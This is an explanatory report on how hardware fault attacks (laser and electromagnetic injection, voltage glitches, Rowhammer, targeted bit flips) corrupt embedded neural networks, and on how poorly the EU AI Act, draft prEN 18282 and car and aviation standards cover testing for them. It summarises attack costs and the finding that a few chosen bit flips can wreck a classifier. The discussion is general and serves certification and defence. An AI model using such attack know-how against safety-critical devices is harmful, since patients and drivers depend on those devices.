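# Certifying safety-critical embedded AI against hardware attacks: what an evaluation would need to show

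## How a hardware fault changes what a neural network does

An embedded neural network is a trained network running on a chip inside a device, such as an infusion pump or a car's braking assistant, instead of on a remote server. In a hardware attack, someone disturbs the chip so that it stores, reads or computes numbers incorrectly, and the network gives a wrong answer even though its training was sound and its input was genuine. Many safety-critical products must be certified before they go on sale, and certification depends on testing. Testing embedded networks against hardware attacks is a young discipline that borrows from two older ones, the safety engineering of aircraft and industrial plants and the security testing of smartcards.

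### One inference on a microcontroller

An inference is a single run of the network, which takes in a camera image or a sensor reading and produces an answer. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the total on.

*Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) includes code that computes a neuron's output on a microcontroller, a small computer with its processor and memory on one chip. Each pass through the loop loads one input and one weight, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. After the neuron's last weight, the code shifts the total right by a fixed number of bits, which roughly divides it by a power of two. It then clamps the result to the 8-bit range, so anything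 above 127 becomes 127 and anything below -128 becomes -128. An activation function follows, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result becomes an input to the next layer. In a classifier, the highest output of the last layer gives the predicted class.

Microcontrollers have little memory, often a few hundred kilobytes according to Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, which is the main reason why the weights are small integers. Training normally produces them as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces each learned weight w with an integer q and keeps one scale s for a whole group of weights:

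q = clamp(round(w / s), -127, 127), so that w ≈ s × q

The limits here come from the *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* for LiteRT, Google's software for running networks on small devices. With a scale of 0.01, a learned weight of 0.052 becomes the integer 5, and the chip computes as though the weight were 0.05. The weights then take up a quarter of the space, and according to Abushahla and colleagues, each multiply-and-add uses about a twentieth of the energy. Eight bits is a common width, but an evaluator can't assume it, because some of the chips listed in *DIAPASON* (2026), a paper on compressing networks for microcontrollers, accept weights of 4, 2 or even 1 bit.

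On a typical 32-bit microcontroller, Flash stores the weights and keeps them without power, while SRAM, the fast working memory, holds the intermediate results (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, 2021). One very small network in *Deep Microcompression* (2026) has 16,384 bytes of weights in Flash and needs only 1,296 bytes of SRAM. Bigger devices load their weights into DRAM, a denser memory that holds each bit as a small electric charge.

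How long a fault lasts depends on where it occurs. A wrong weight bit in DRAM stays wrong until something overwrites it, so a single fault can corrupt every inference until then. In the 2023 laser experiments of Dumont and colleagues, the fault changed weights as the processor read them from Flash. The stored values remained intact, so inspecting the Flash afterwards would not reveal the fault.

### One wrong bit

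Chips normally store signed integers in two's complement, in which the top bit counts negatively. An 8-bit weight with bits b7 down to b0 has the value

-128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

As a signed 8-bit integer, the weight 5 is stored as 00000101 (4 + 1). If a fault sets the top bit, which is worth -128, the weight becomes 10000101, or 5 - 128 = -123. With an input of 10, the weight's contribution to the neuron's total changes from 50 to -1,230. A fault in the lowest bit would change the weight to 4 and the contribution to 40, which is not far from an ordinary rounding error.

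Suppose the neuron's other weights contribute 1,000 and the code divides the total by 16. Without the fault, the total is 1,050 and the neuron outputs 65. With the fault, the total is -230, the shift gives -15, and ReLU turns that into zero, so the neuron contributes nothing for this input. A range check on the weights would not catch the fault, because -123 is a valid weight. Narrower weights don't remove the problem either, because the top bit of a 4-bit weight is worth 8 instead of 128, which is still half of the available range.

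The fault in the example forces a bit to 1, which is called a bit-set. If the weight had been negative, its top bit would already have been 1 and the fault would have changed nothing. A bit-flip inverts the bit whatever its value, so it would turn -123 back into 5. Evaluators record which of these faults a disturbance can cause, in which memory, and how many at once. This record is called a fault model, and a test result means little without it.

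A fault may not change the network's final answer, because a trained network can tolerate a good deal of error. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated 100 random bit flips in the weights of a quantised image classifier, ResNet-18, and found that it lost less than 1% accuracy. When their search algorithm chose the bits, flipping 13 of the 93 million bits cut the same network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

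Quantisation explains part of that slack, because no single flip can move an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps. But some of a network's numbers keep higher precision. The running total needs 32 bits to avoid overflowing, and each neuron's bias, a learned constant that the code adds to the total, usually has 32 bits as well. Flipping the top bit of a bias moves the total by about two billion, which holds the neuron's output at one end of its range whatever the input. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the difference on another version of ResNet-18. A single random flip lowered accuracy by a median of 0 percentage points when it hit the 8-bit weights and 75 when it hit the high-precision values. In the image and speech networks they tried, the 8-bit values hold up to 99.8% of the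 parameter bits. An evaluator who scatters flips evenly over such a network will therefore hardly ever hit the high-precision values, and may well conclude that the network is robust.

A fault can also disrupt the program's execution while leaving every stored number intact. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) surveys physical experiments. In many of them, the processor skipped an instruction, so that a loop ended early or an activation function returned the wrong value.

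### Accidents, attacks, leaks and misleading inputs

Hardware faults can occur without an attack. High-energy particles flip bits, memory cells wear out, and chips make mistakes when designers lower the supply voltage too far to save energy. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down at cruising altitude without a command from its pilots, and four weeks later Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. The Belgian solar-monitoring centre SIDC objects in *Single Event Upset* that no solar particle storm was under way that day, and says a cosmic ray is the more likely cause. When Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* in May 2026, the accident investigation was still open.

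A deliberate fault can be physically the same as an accidental one, in that a single bit is wrong at one moment. But an attacker chooses when and where the fault occurs, sometimes down to the bit, and can try again after a miss.

A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary with the numbers it processes. An attacker who records this side-channel leakage can work out the network's structure or some of its weights. The leakage does not alter the chip or cause wrong answers by itself, but it can help an attacker choose which bits to target with a fault, and it can expose a model that was expensive to train.

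The best-known attack on neural networks, the adversarial input, changes the network's input and leaves the hardware intact. For instance, an attacker might add graffiti to a road sign. A human driver would ignore the graffiti, but the network gives the wrong answer even though the chip works as designed. Protecting the memory does not prevent this. However, a hardware fault can also alter the input. In their 2021 overview, Dumont and colleagues took a picture of a horse that a network classified correctly, picked ten sensitive pixels and tried every single-bit flip in them; 19 of those flips were each enough to change the answer. If an attacker flipped one of those bits in a picture already in the device's memory, an evaluator would have to count it as a hardware fault, since the camera had delivered a correct image.

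### How an attacker causes a fault

The signals in a digital circuit have to settle before each tick of its clock. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply and slows the signals down, while a clock glitch makes a tick come early. In both cases, the circuit captures a value before it has settled. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, estimates that the equipment costs between 50 and 600 dollars. However, the disturbance reaches the whole chip and is hard to aim.

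To cause a fault with an electromagnetic pulse, an attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and induces a brief voltage in one region of it, without needing to open the package. The effect is local but too broad to reliably target a single bit. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $4,000 to more than $10,000.

A laser can target a single bit. Its light produces a current in the transistors it strikes, and in Flash memory that extra current makes a stored 0 read as a 1. The attacker first has to open the package and expose the silicon. A precise set-up can cost more than 50,000 dollars, although crude ones start at about 500.

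Unlike the other attacks, Rowhammer needs neither equipment nor physical access. A program repeatedly reads the same rows of a DRAM chip until charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attack is a threat when the weights are stored in DRAM and the attacker can run their own software on the device. It does not apply to a microcontroller that has only Flash and SRAM.

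### Who certifies, and against what

In product certification, the developer builds the device, states what it withstands, and hands over documents and samples. Evaluators at an independent test laboratory then try to prove the statement wrong. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues or refuses the certificate. The regulator sets the rules, decides which products need a certificate, and can order an unsafe product out of use. Industries divide this work differently, and in aviation the regulator itself certifies the aircraft. For AI, the laboratory's evaluation is the part that still lacks much of its method. CEA-Leti, the French research institute behind much of the laser work on embedded networks, writes in *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* that "You can't certify without first evaluating."

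The A320 recall illustrates how these roles interact, although the computer at fault, developed by the supplier Thales, ran ordinary control software. Airbus traced the weakness to a recent software release, L104, and told airlines on 28 November 2025 to return to the previous one. The European and American regulators, EASA and the FAA, issued emergency directives the same day. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that no second channel cross-checked, though he admits this is a guess. Whatever the cause, a software update had changed how well the aircraft withstood a hardware fault. A certificate therefore has to name the exact model, software, chip and configuration it covers, a combination evaluators call the target of evaluation.

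Safety engineering traditionally deals with random faults and security with deliberate ones, but in robots and other machines that act physically, both kinds of fault often lead to the same collision, according to a survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From bits to atoms*. The methods still differ greatly, because a safety engineer needs a rate. SIDC reports that at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, memory in aircraft could suffer around 60 upsets per gigabyte per hour. At that rate, 256 kilobytes of 8-bit weights would suffer one upset every 65 hours, and one upset in eight would strike the top bit of a weight. The engineer then multiplies by the chance that such an upset changes the output and that the wrong output injures somebody, and compares the result with a permitted rate. Redundancy greatly reduces the estimated risk. When Daniels worked on the landing gear software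 of the Airbus A380, the developers kept three copies of every critical value, since a stray particle will normally corrupt only one of them.

A security evaluator can't start from a fault rate, because nobody knows how often someone will attack a given insulin pump, and an attacker will not choose bits at random. The evaluator instead assumes an attacker who picks the worst fault available. In their 2023 experiments, Dumont and colleagues give this attacker perfect knowledge of the model, unlimited queries and full access to the device or to copies of it. Keeping three copies of a value then helps only if the attacker can't corrupt two of them. A low success rate also gives little protection. Liu and colleagues quote about 2% for electromagnetic pulses, so an attacker with the device on a bench would need about fifty tries on average.

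Random trials work well for safety engineering, but a security evaluator can learn very little from them about the worst case. There are roughly 10^94 ways to choose 13 of the 93 million bits in ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 bits at random, which showed the effect of an ordinary choice, but they needed a directed search to find a ruinous one.

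## What AI laws and safety standards ask for, and where hardware attacks fall

A company that sells an infusion pump with embedded AI in the European Union will soon have to address both random and deliberate faults under a single law. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to the high-risk ones. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the regulated product itself, and if the legislation for that product requires an outside body to assess it. Many infusion pumps with AI would meet both conditions.

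### Article 15 of the AI Act

In 2024 the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, listed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 covers the last three and requires an appropriate level of each throughout the system's life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, is responsible for meeting these requirements.

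Two paragraphs of Article 15 bear on hardware faults. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Measures can include redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. A cosmic ray that flips a bit of a weight causes a fault inside the system. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who flips the same bit with a laser alters the outputs, so the attack falls under this general duty.

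Paragraph 5 lists attacks specific to AI that a provider must address where appropriate: data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Hardware faults aren't on the list, but the list adds to the general duty and doesn't limit it. Recital 76, in the Act's preamble, also mentions attacks through the underlying ICT infrastructure (the ordinary computing equipment on which an AI system runs) and states that providers should take that equipment into account.

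The law therefore covers faults in stored weights, but it gives a laboratory no fault model, number of faults to withstand or pass mark to test against. The documentation rules in Annex IV are a little more concrete. A provider must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the cybersecurity measures and the test procedures, and must keep signed and dated test reports. The hardware description helps an evaluator define the target of evaluation, but a provider could complete all the documentation without testing how the system behaves when bits are flipped.

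Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may prove compliance another way, but they must then make the whole argument themselves.

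### Fixed dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). In response, the EU postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as recruitment or biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices.

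The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and Council chose fixed delays instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the infusion pump's manufacturer must comply with Article 15 in August 2028 even if no standard explains how to test for a wrong weight. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, in an announcement dated 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so a laboratory can't use it to test a chip.

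A further concession exempts later units of a product from the new duties if the manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type before the deadline and does not significantly change the design. This gives the manufacturer a reason to keep an old design, even one with no protection against faults.

Article 15 of the Act applies only indirectly to cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Annex I divides product laws into two sections, and the article applies directly only to products in Section A. For Section B, which includes vehicles and civil aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 15, into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own law. In aviation this duty comes from Article 108, where the omnibus made only a technical correction, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A carmaker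 therefore deals with a type-approval authority, and an aircraft manufacturer with an aviation regulator.

The omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, the Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation already requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". If a robot relies on a network to detect people, that data includes the network's weights. The phrase covers both particle strikes and laser attacks, which makes it one of the clearest legal statements on weight faults, although it too specifies no test.

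### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft better known as prEN 18282, is the nearest thing to a test specification for paragraph 5. A working group on AI cybersecurity wrote it, and CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026. Its stated purpose is to support Article 15(5), and it follows that paragraph's wording closely. Clause 10 contains measures against the same five problems, with misleading inputs listed as evasion. The provider has to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. The clause ends with a short part on generative models.

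The introduction mentions that AI systems depend on hardware, but it leaves conventional cybersecurity for the supporting ICT infrastructure outside the draft's scope because other standards typically cover it. Whether a hardware attack is in scope therefore depends on what counts as conventional cybersecurity, which the draft defines as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". This definition is hard to apply to a laser pulse aimed at a memory cell. The pulse itself is not specific to AI, but the choice of cell is, because finding the few ruinous bits among millions requires calculations on the network itself. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the draft covers such an attack.

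An evaluator who tries to fit a fault in a stored weight into one of the five categories will find data poisoning a poor match, since nobody has touched the training data. However, the draft's definition also includes poisoning the data used during inference, so it might cover a camera image that an attacker corrupts in the device's memory. Model poisoning involves components used in training, whereas the fault occurs in a finished model on a customer's device. The usual defence, in which the provider checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when the device starts, will catch an altered file but miss a laser fault that changes weights only as the processor reads them from Flash.

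The draft defines evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour "on specific input or classes of inputs". This could cover some hardware attacks, because the definition does not require the attacker to change the input. For example, an attacker who sets one weight bit so that the network stops recognising motorcycles would meet it. But the draft's scope equates evasion with inputs designed to cause a mistake. A provider who had tested only inputs would cite that sentence, and would probably prevail over an evaluator who argued that evasion includes hardware attacks.

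The remaining category, model flaws, is the vaguest. A network that fails when a single bit changes arguably has a flaw. But the network computes correctly from the weights it receives, so the flaw could just as well be in the memory.

Leakage raises a similar difficulty. The definition of a confidentiality attack includes the extraction of model parameters, and a note to it describes such attacks as exploiting "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". Querying a network thousands of times and training a copy on the answers fits that description. An attacker can also obtain the weights by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a nearby probe, but an emission is hardly an output in the ordinary sense, so a provider could reasonably conclude that side channels belong to conventional security.

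Clause 11 of the draft sets the tests. The table of contents from DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), lists headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team testing, in which testers combine methods as a real attacker might. Other headings cover the events in a product's life that trigger a new test, the attacker's assumed knowledge, and acceptance criteria. No heading covers fault injection, and the entire clause takes up about four pages. A red team could choose to include hardware faults, but nothing in the headings would require a provider to pay for that.

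The draft also has no normative references, so it makes no other standard compulsory. An annex lists related standards, but only for information, and a provider can follow the whole draft without consulting a chip security standard. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. That flexibility makes sense in a young field, but it also lets a provider who has no equipment for fault testing argue for a paper analysis instead.

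Some points depend on the full text, which DIN sells from about 150 euros:

- Annex D is binding and lists the AI-specific assets to protect. If it includes the weights as they sit in the device's memory, an evaluator can argue that a change to them is an attack on a listed asset.
- Clauses 7.3 and 8.3 define the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and could admit or exclude physical disturbance outright.
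- The requirements under "Model or algorithm exploitation testing" might be broad enough to include changed parameters.
- Annex ZA shows which parts of the Act the standard aims to cover, and so how far the presumption of conformity will reach.

Encouragingly, the draft defines a system's "environment" to include physical factors, so a provider who analyses the deployment of a roadside camera should at least record that strangers can reach it. Under the draft, this analysis feeds into the system's overall risk management, which CEN and CENELEC cover in a separate draft, prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finalised prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the draft's public enquiry.

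The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the enquiry's result by early December. In late October, the European Parliament's timeline still listed every standard for high-risk AI except EN 18286 as in development.

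The procedure makes late corrections difficult. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards with a positive enquiry vote could skip the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition may well appear without fault tests, even if somebody pointed out in June 2026 that they were missing.

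### A robustness standard without a draft

Standards work on paragraph 4 of Article 15, which mentions faults inside the system, is further behind. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* described Part 2 of another planned standard, prEN 18229, as covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, gave the subject of Part 2 as transparency. The committee then opened projects for two new parts on 4 August 2026. Part 4 will cover accuracy, according to DIN. Part 5 is on robustness, and its entry in the DIN catalogue lists no draft.

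A DIN entry for Part 2 could mislead anyone searching for the robustness standard. It still carries the old title "Accuracy and robustness" and offers a draft dated January 2027, but its abstract is about transparency.

Because work on Part 5 started late, its text is still open, and the committee could decide that "faults" include wrong bits in stored weights and require providers to test for them. The drafting, the public enquiry and the Commission's review all have to fit into the two years before the rules apply to medical devices.

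### Cars: one standard for accidents, another for attackers

The car industry has much older rules for faulty electronics. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly even when something in it fails. Engineers give each hazard a level from A to D according to how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Unintended full braking or steering would typically be level D, for which the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

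To show that they meet the target, engineers add up the failure rates of the parts and subtract what the protections catch:

remaining rate = failure rate × (1 - share of failures caught)

Suppose the memory that holds a network's weights suffers 1,000 upsets per billion hours, and an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits to reveal wrong ones, catches 99% of them. That leaves ten per billion hours, or one per 100 million hours. These alone would use up the allowance for level D, unless the engineers can show that many of them do no harm.

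This reasoning is sound for particle strikes but not for attacks, because the 99% describes the mix of errors that occurs naturally. A common type of code corrects one wrong bit in a memory word and detects two, but it can miss three or "correct" them to another wrong value. Three wrong bits very rarely occur in one word by chance, but an attacker may be able to cause them deliberately. The standard also uses "fault injection" for tests in which engineers insert faults to see whether a protection reacts. A developer can therefore truthfully report fault injection without having looked for the worst fault, so an evaluator should ask how the developer chose the faults.

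Deliberate attacks come under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. A team identifies what an attacker could damage, traces the possible attack paths, and rates each path for feasibility and impact. The team may rate feasibility by the effort an attack takes, much as chip certification does, or solely by the access it requires. Under the second method, network attacks get the highest rating and attacks that need physical access get the lowest, "very low". Voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers therefore all start at "very low", and the team may accept the risk without any test.

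That would be reasonable if a physical attack harmed only the car on the bench, but an attacker could use that car to learn which weight bits matter and then try to reach the same bits in other cars through software. UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity management a condition of type approval in Europe, does list physical manipulation of electronic hardware as an example threat. Neither document contains anything specific to neural networks.

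ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the car industry's document on AI safety. ISO uses a PAS, or publicly available specification, to publish quickly, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements, as well as design errors and outputs that aren't good enough. Carmakers therefore have one document that connects AI with random faults and another that deals with attackers in any electronic system. Someone still has to combine the two, and neither document assigns that job to a particular person.

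### Aircraft: physical attacks fall outside the definition

European certification rules for large aeroplanes are stricter about accidents. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers read as less than once in a billion flight hours, and it must not result from any single failure. One flipped weight bit therefore must not be able to bring down an aircraft, however unlikely the flip is. Manufacturers usually meet the rule with independent channels that check each other.

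These rules depend on developers being able to trace each line of code to a requirement, which they can't do with learned weights. To address this, EUROCAE, the European body for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It describes a development process for machine learning, from data collection to implementation on the aircraft's hardware. The first edition concentrates on networks that stop learning before they enter service. For random hardware faults, the standard relies on the existing aircraft safety assessment. The committees plan to cover security in a separate report.

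Aviation's general security standard, ED-202A/DO-326A, covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but by definition excludes physical attacks. It would therefore cover malicious software that used Rowhammer to flip weight bits in another program's memory on a shared computer, but not a laser attack that produced the same wrong bits.

This division is sensible for an airliner, because guards and locked doors protect the electronics bay. It would suit a small drone much less well, because someone can steal a drone and spend months working on it at a bench.

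### General standards for functional safety and robustness

Outside cars and aircraft, many industries build on IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety. Like ISO 26262, it sets limits for random hardware failures. It also states that developers should analyse security threats if the hazard analysis shows that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies functional safety to AI. It discusses AI hardware and, separately, malicious inputs. An evaluator will find useful ideas in it but cannot certify anything against it, because a technical report contains guidance, not requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Portail Qualité listed that series as still under development in July 2026. It is not yet clear whether the final text will cover more than random faults, but a functional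 safety document would normally leave attacks to other publications.

A different family of standards, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2 is *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), from BSI, the British standards body. Its title specifies formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a property holds in every case, not just the cases tested. Part 3, on statistical methods, reached the draft stage in February 2026, according to BSI.

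A typical property for such a proof concerns small changes to the input. Write f(x, w) for the class that a network with weights w gives to an input x. The evaluator wants to prove that

f(x', w) = f(x, w) for every x' within a small distance of x

For a hardware fault, the input stays fixed and the weights change:

f(x, w') = f(x, w) for every w' that differs from w in at most k bits

An evaluator cannot infer the second statement from a proof of the first. A network may give a steady answer under any amount of camera noise and still fail when the top bit of one weight changes. In principle the second statement can also be proved, and for very small networks with k = 1 an evaluator could try every case. The earlier 16,384-byte network has 131,072 weight bits to test one at a time, but 8.6 billion combinations of two faults.

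### What a screening of 886 standards found

ISO/IEC 24029 matters here because GuardAI, an EU-funded project on almost exactly this subject, chose it. GuardAI covers the robustness and security of AI in safety-critical devices such as drones and autonomous vehicles. For the project's *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards (734 published, 152 in draft) from five committees that work on AI, information security or testing. They screened the titles for four themes: AI robustness, trustworthiness, cybersecurity of AI systems, and reliability of safety-critical systems. They then checked the scopes and kept 28 published standards and 19 drafts. From the published standards, they chose ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 for detailed study as directly relevant to safety-critical networks.

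Mavroyiannos and colleagues expect these two standards to provide a recognised baseline for robustness claims and certification. That is a fair expectation for changed inputs. But the methods are described as quantifying resilience to input perturbations and adversarial attacks, so a device could satisfy them and still have no protection against a fault in its weights.

The result reflects the scope of the search as well as the content of the standards. None of the four themes mentions hardware, faults or tampering, and the five committees don't include those responsible for ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434, IEC 61508 or ED-324/ARP6983. The 28 published standards include TR 104 066, a report by the European body ETSI on security testing of AI. It covers tests of machine-learning components but not their integration with the rest of the system, and weight faults arise in that integration, between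 the model and the chip. ETSI's 2022 report *The role of hardware in security of AI* does address hardware, but it is a survey and sets no tests.

The table shows which faults each document addresses.

| Document | Random hardware faults | Deliberate hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| prEN 18282 (AI cybersecurity) | No | Unclear, and no test heading for them |
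| prEN 18229-5 (AI robustness) | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| ISO 26262 (car safety) | Yes | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (car security) | No | Yes, but nothing specific to networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in cars) | Yes | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (AI in aviation) | Through the existing aircraft safety assessment | No, security report planned |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | Yes, as guidance | No, only malicious inputs |
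| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (its successor) | Expected | Open |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (network robustness) | No | No |

### Do embedded networks need a rule of their own?

One can argue that AI laws and standards don't need their own rules on hardware attacks. Model weights and cryptographic keys are both numbers in memory, so a chip that withstands a laser attack protects both, whatever the numbers represent. Smartcard laboratories have tested chips against such attacks for decades under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for security certification. Functional safety covers accidents. For ordinary connected products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect stored data, programs and configuration against manipulation, and it has a separate category for tamper-resistant microcontrollers. The first standard supporting the act was published on 18 November 2026, according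 to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Another rule for AI would add paperwork and might contradict the existing ones. CEN-CENELEC use similar reasoning when they leave the infrastructure to established ICT standards.

Most existing hardware protection also applies to embedded networks. They don't need a special kind of memory, and a laboratory that can aim a laser at a stored key can aim it at a stored weight. But the existing rules have gaps where safety-critical networks run. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aircraft because they have their own legislation. The chips certified to the highest levels are mostly small ones that protect keys in bank cards and passports, whereas networks tend to run on general-purpose microcontrollers and accelerators.

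Even with a certified chip, an evaluator would still need to find out whether a fault matters to the network, which the certificate can't show. An attack on a smartcard has clearly succeeded if the attacker has the key or has got past the PIN check. A wrong bit in a network may change nothing or, as Abumandour and colleagues found, ruin its accuracy. A chip laboratory might report that an attacker can set one chosen bit per read with two weeks of work. Whether this is tolerable depends on which network the customer loads, and the chipmaker doesn't know that. The answer can also change with the next software update, while the chip and its certificate stay the same.

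Functional safety has the opposite weakness, since it takes the application into account but averages over the faults. Suppose random trials show that 99% of single-bit upsets in the 16,384-byte network are harmless. A safety engineer can properly use that figure to lower the estimated failure rate, but the other 1% still leaves about 1,300 bits that an attacker could target.

Article 15(5) and ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to let a competent evaluator test for attacker-chosen faults in a model's weights, and some evaluators surely will. However, a certificate is only useful if two laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same device. At present, both could follow the standards even if one tested for these faults and the other treated them as outside its responsibility.

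The missing requirement is fairly small and could be a single clause in prEN 18282 or the future prEN 18229-5. It would require providers to state which memory faults remain possible on their chip, and to test what the worst of those faults do to the network. Chip security and functional safety could supply most of the methods. The requirement could also be proportionate, because a provider whose device sits in a locked cabinet could justify a shorter list of faults than a drone maker could. Until such a clause exists, the provider and the laboratory have to agree between themselves on which faults to list.

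## Stating the claim: the system, the attacker and the acceptable loss

No test can refute the bare claim that a network is "robust to hardware attack". Whenever a laboratory makes the network fail, the provider can reply that the fault was unrealistic, the attacker knew too much, or the loss of accuracy was tolerable. The provider and the laboratory therefore have to settle these points before testing starts. A testable claim has the form "this system, under any attack within these limits, still performs at least this well". A single attack within the limits that pushes performance below that level disproves the claim.

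### The target of evaluation

A product name does not identify the system precisely enough, because changes that preserve a network's ordinary accuracy, such as retraining, can alter how a fault affects it. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, attacked networks that differed only in their random training seed, and some needed more than three times as many bit-flips as others.

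The number format can matter even more. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, loaded the weights of four image classifiers into an SRAM chip in 4-megabyte pieces, fired one electromagnetic pulse at each piece and ran the damaged networks on a separate computer. The pulse corrupted roughly 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format. With 32-bit floating-point weights, accuracy fell to chance because about 1.3% of the weights no longer encoded a number and the error spread through every later calculation. The 8-bit version of VGG-11, the largest network, kept its 68% accuracy when the pulse hit the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to 0.15% when the pulse hit the first layers.

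8-bit networks can still fail under such pulses. A single pulse changed only around 0.6% of the weights in one VGG-11 layer because that layer is about 98 megabytes. The 8-bit ResNet-18 is much smaller, and its accuracy never exceeded 6.4% after a pulse, wherever the pulse hit. Networks on microcontrollers are smaller still.

A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular processor, and its settings affect how many bits of those instructions are dangerous. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, compiled one network in three ways and searched the program code for single bits that could reduce the network to guessing if flipped. They found 8,091 in the default build, 27,328 when the compiler did not merge neighbouring operations, and 10,999 when it avoided the processor's wide vector instructions. Because these bits are in the program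 code, an evaluation that examined only the network's weights would have missed them all.

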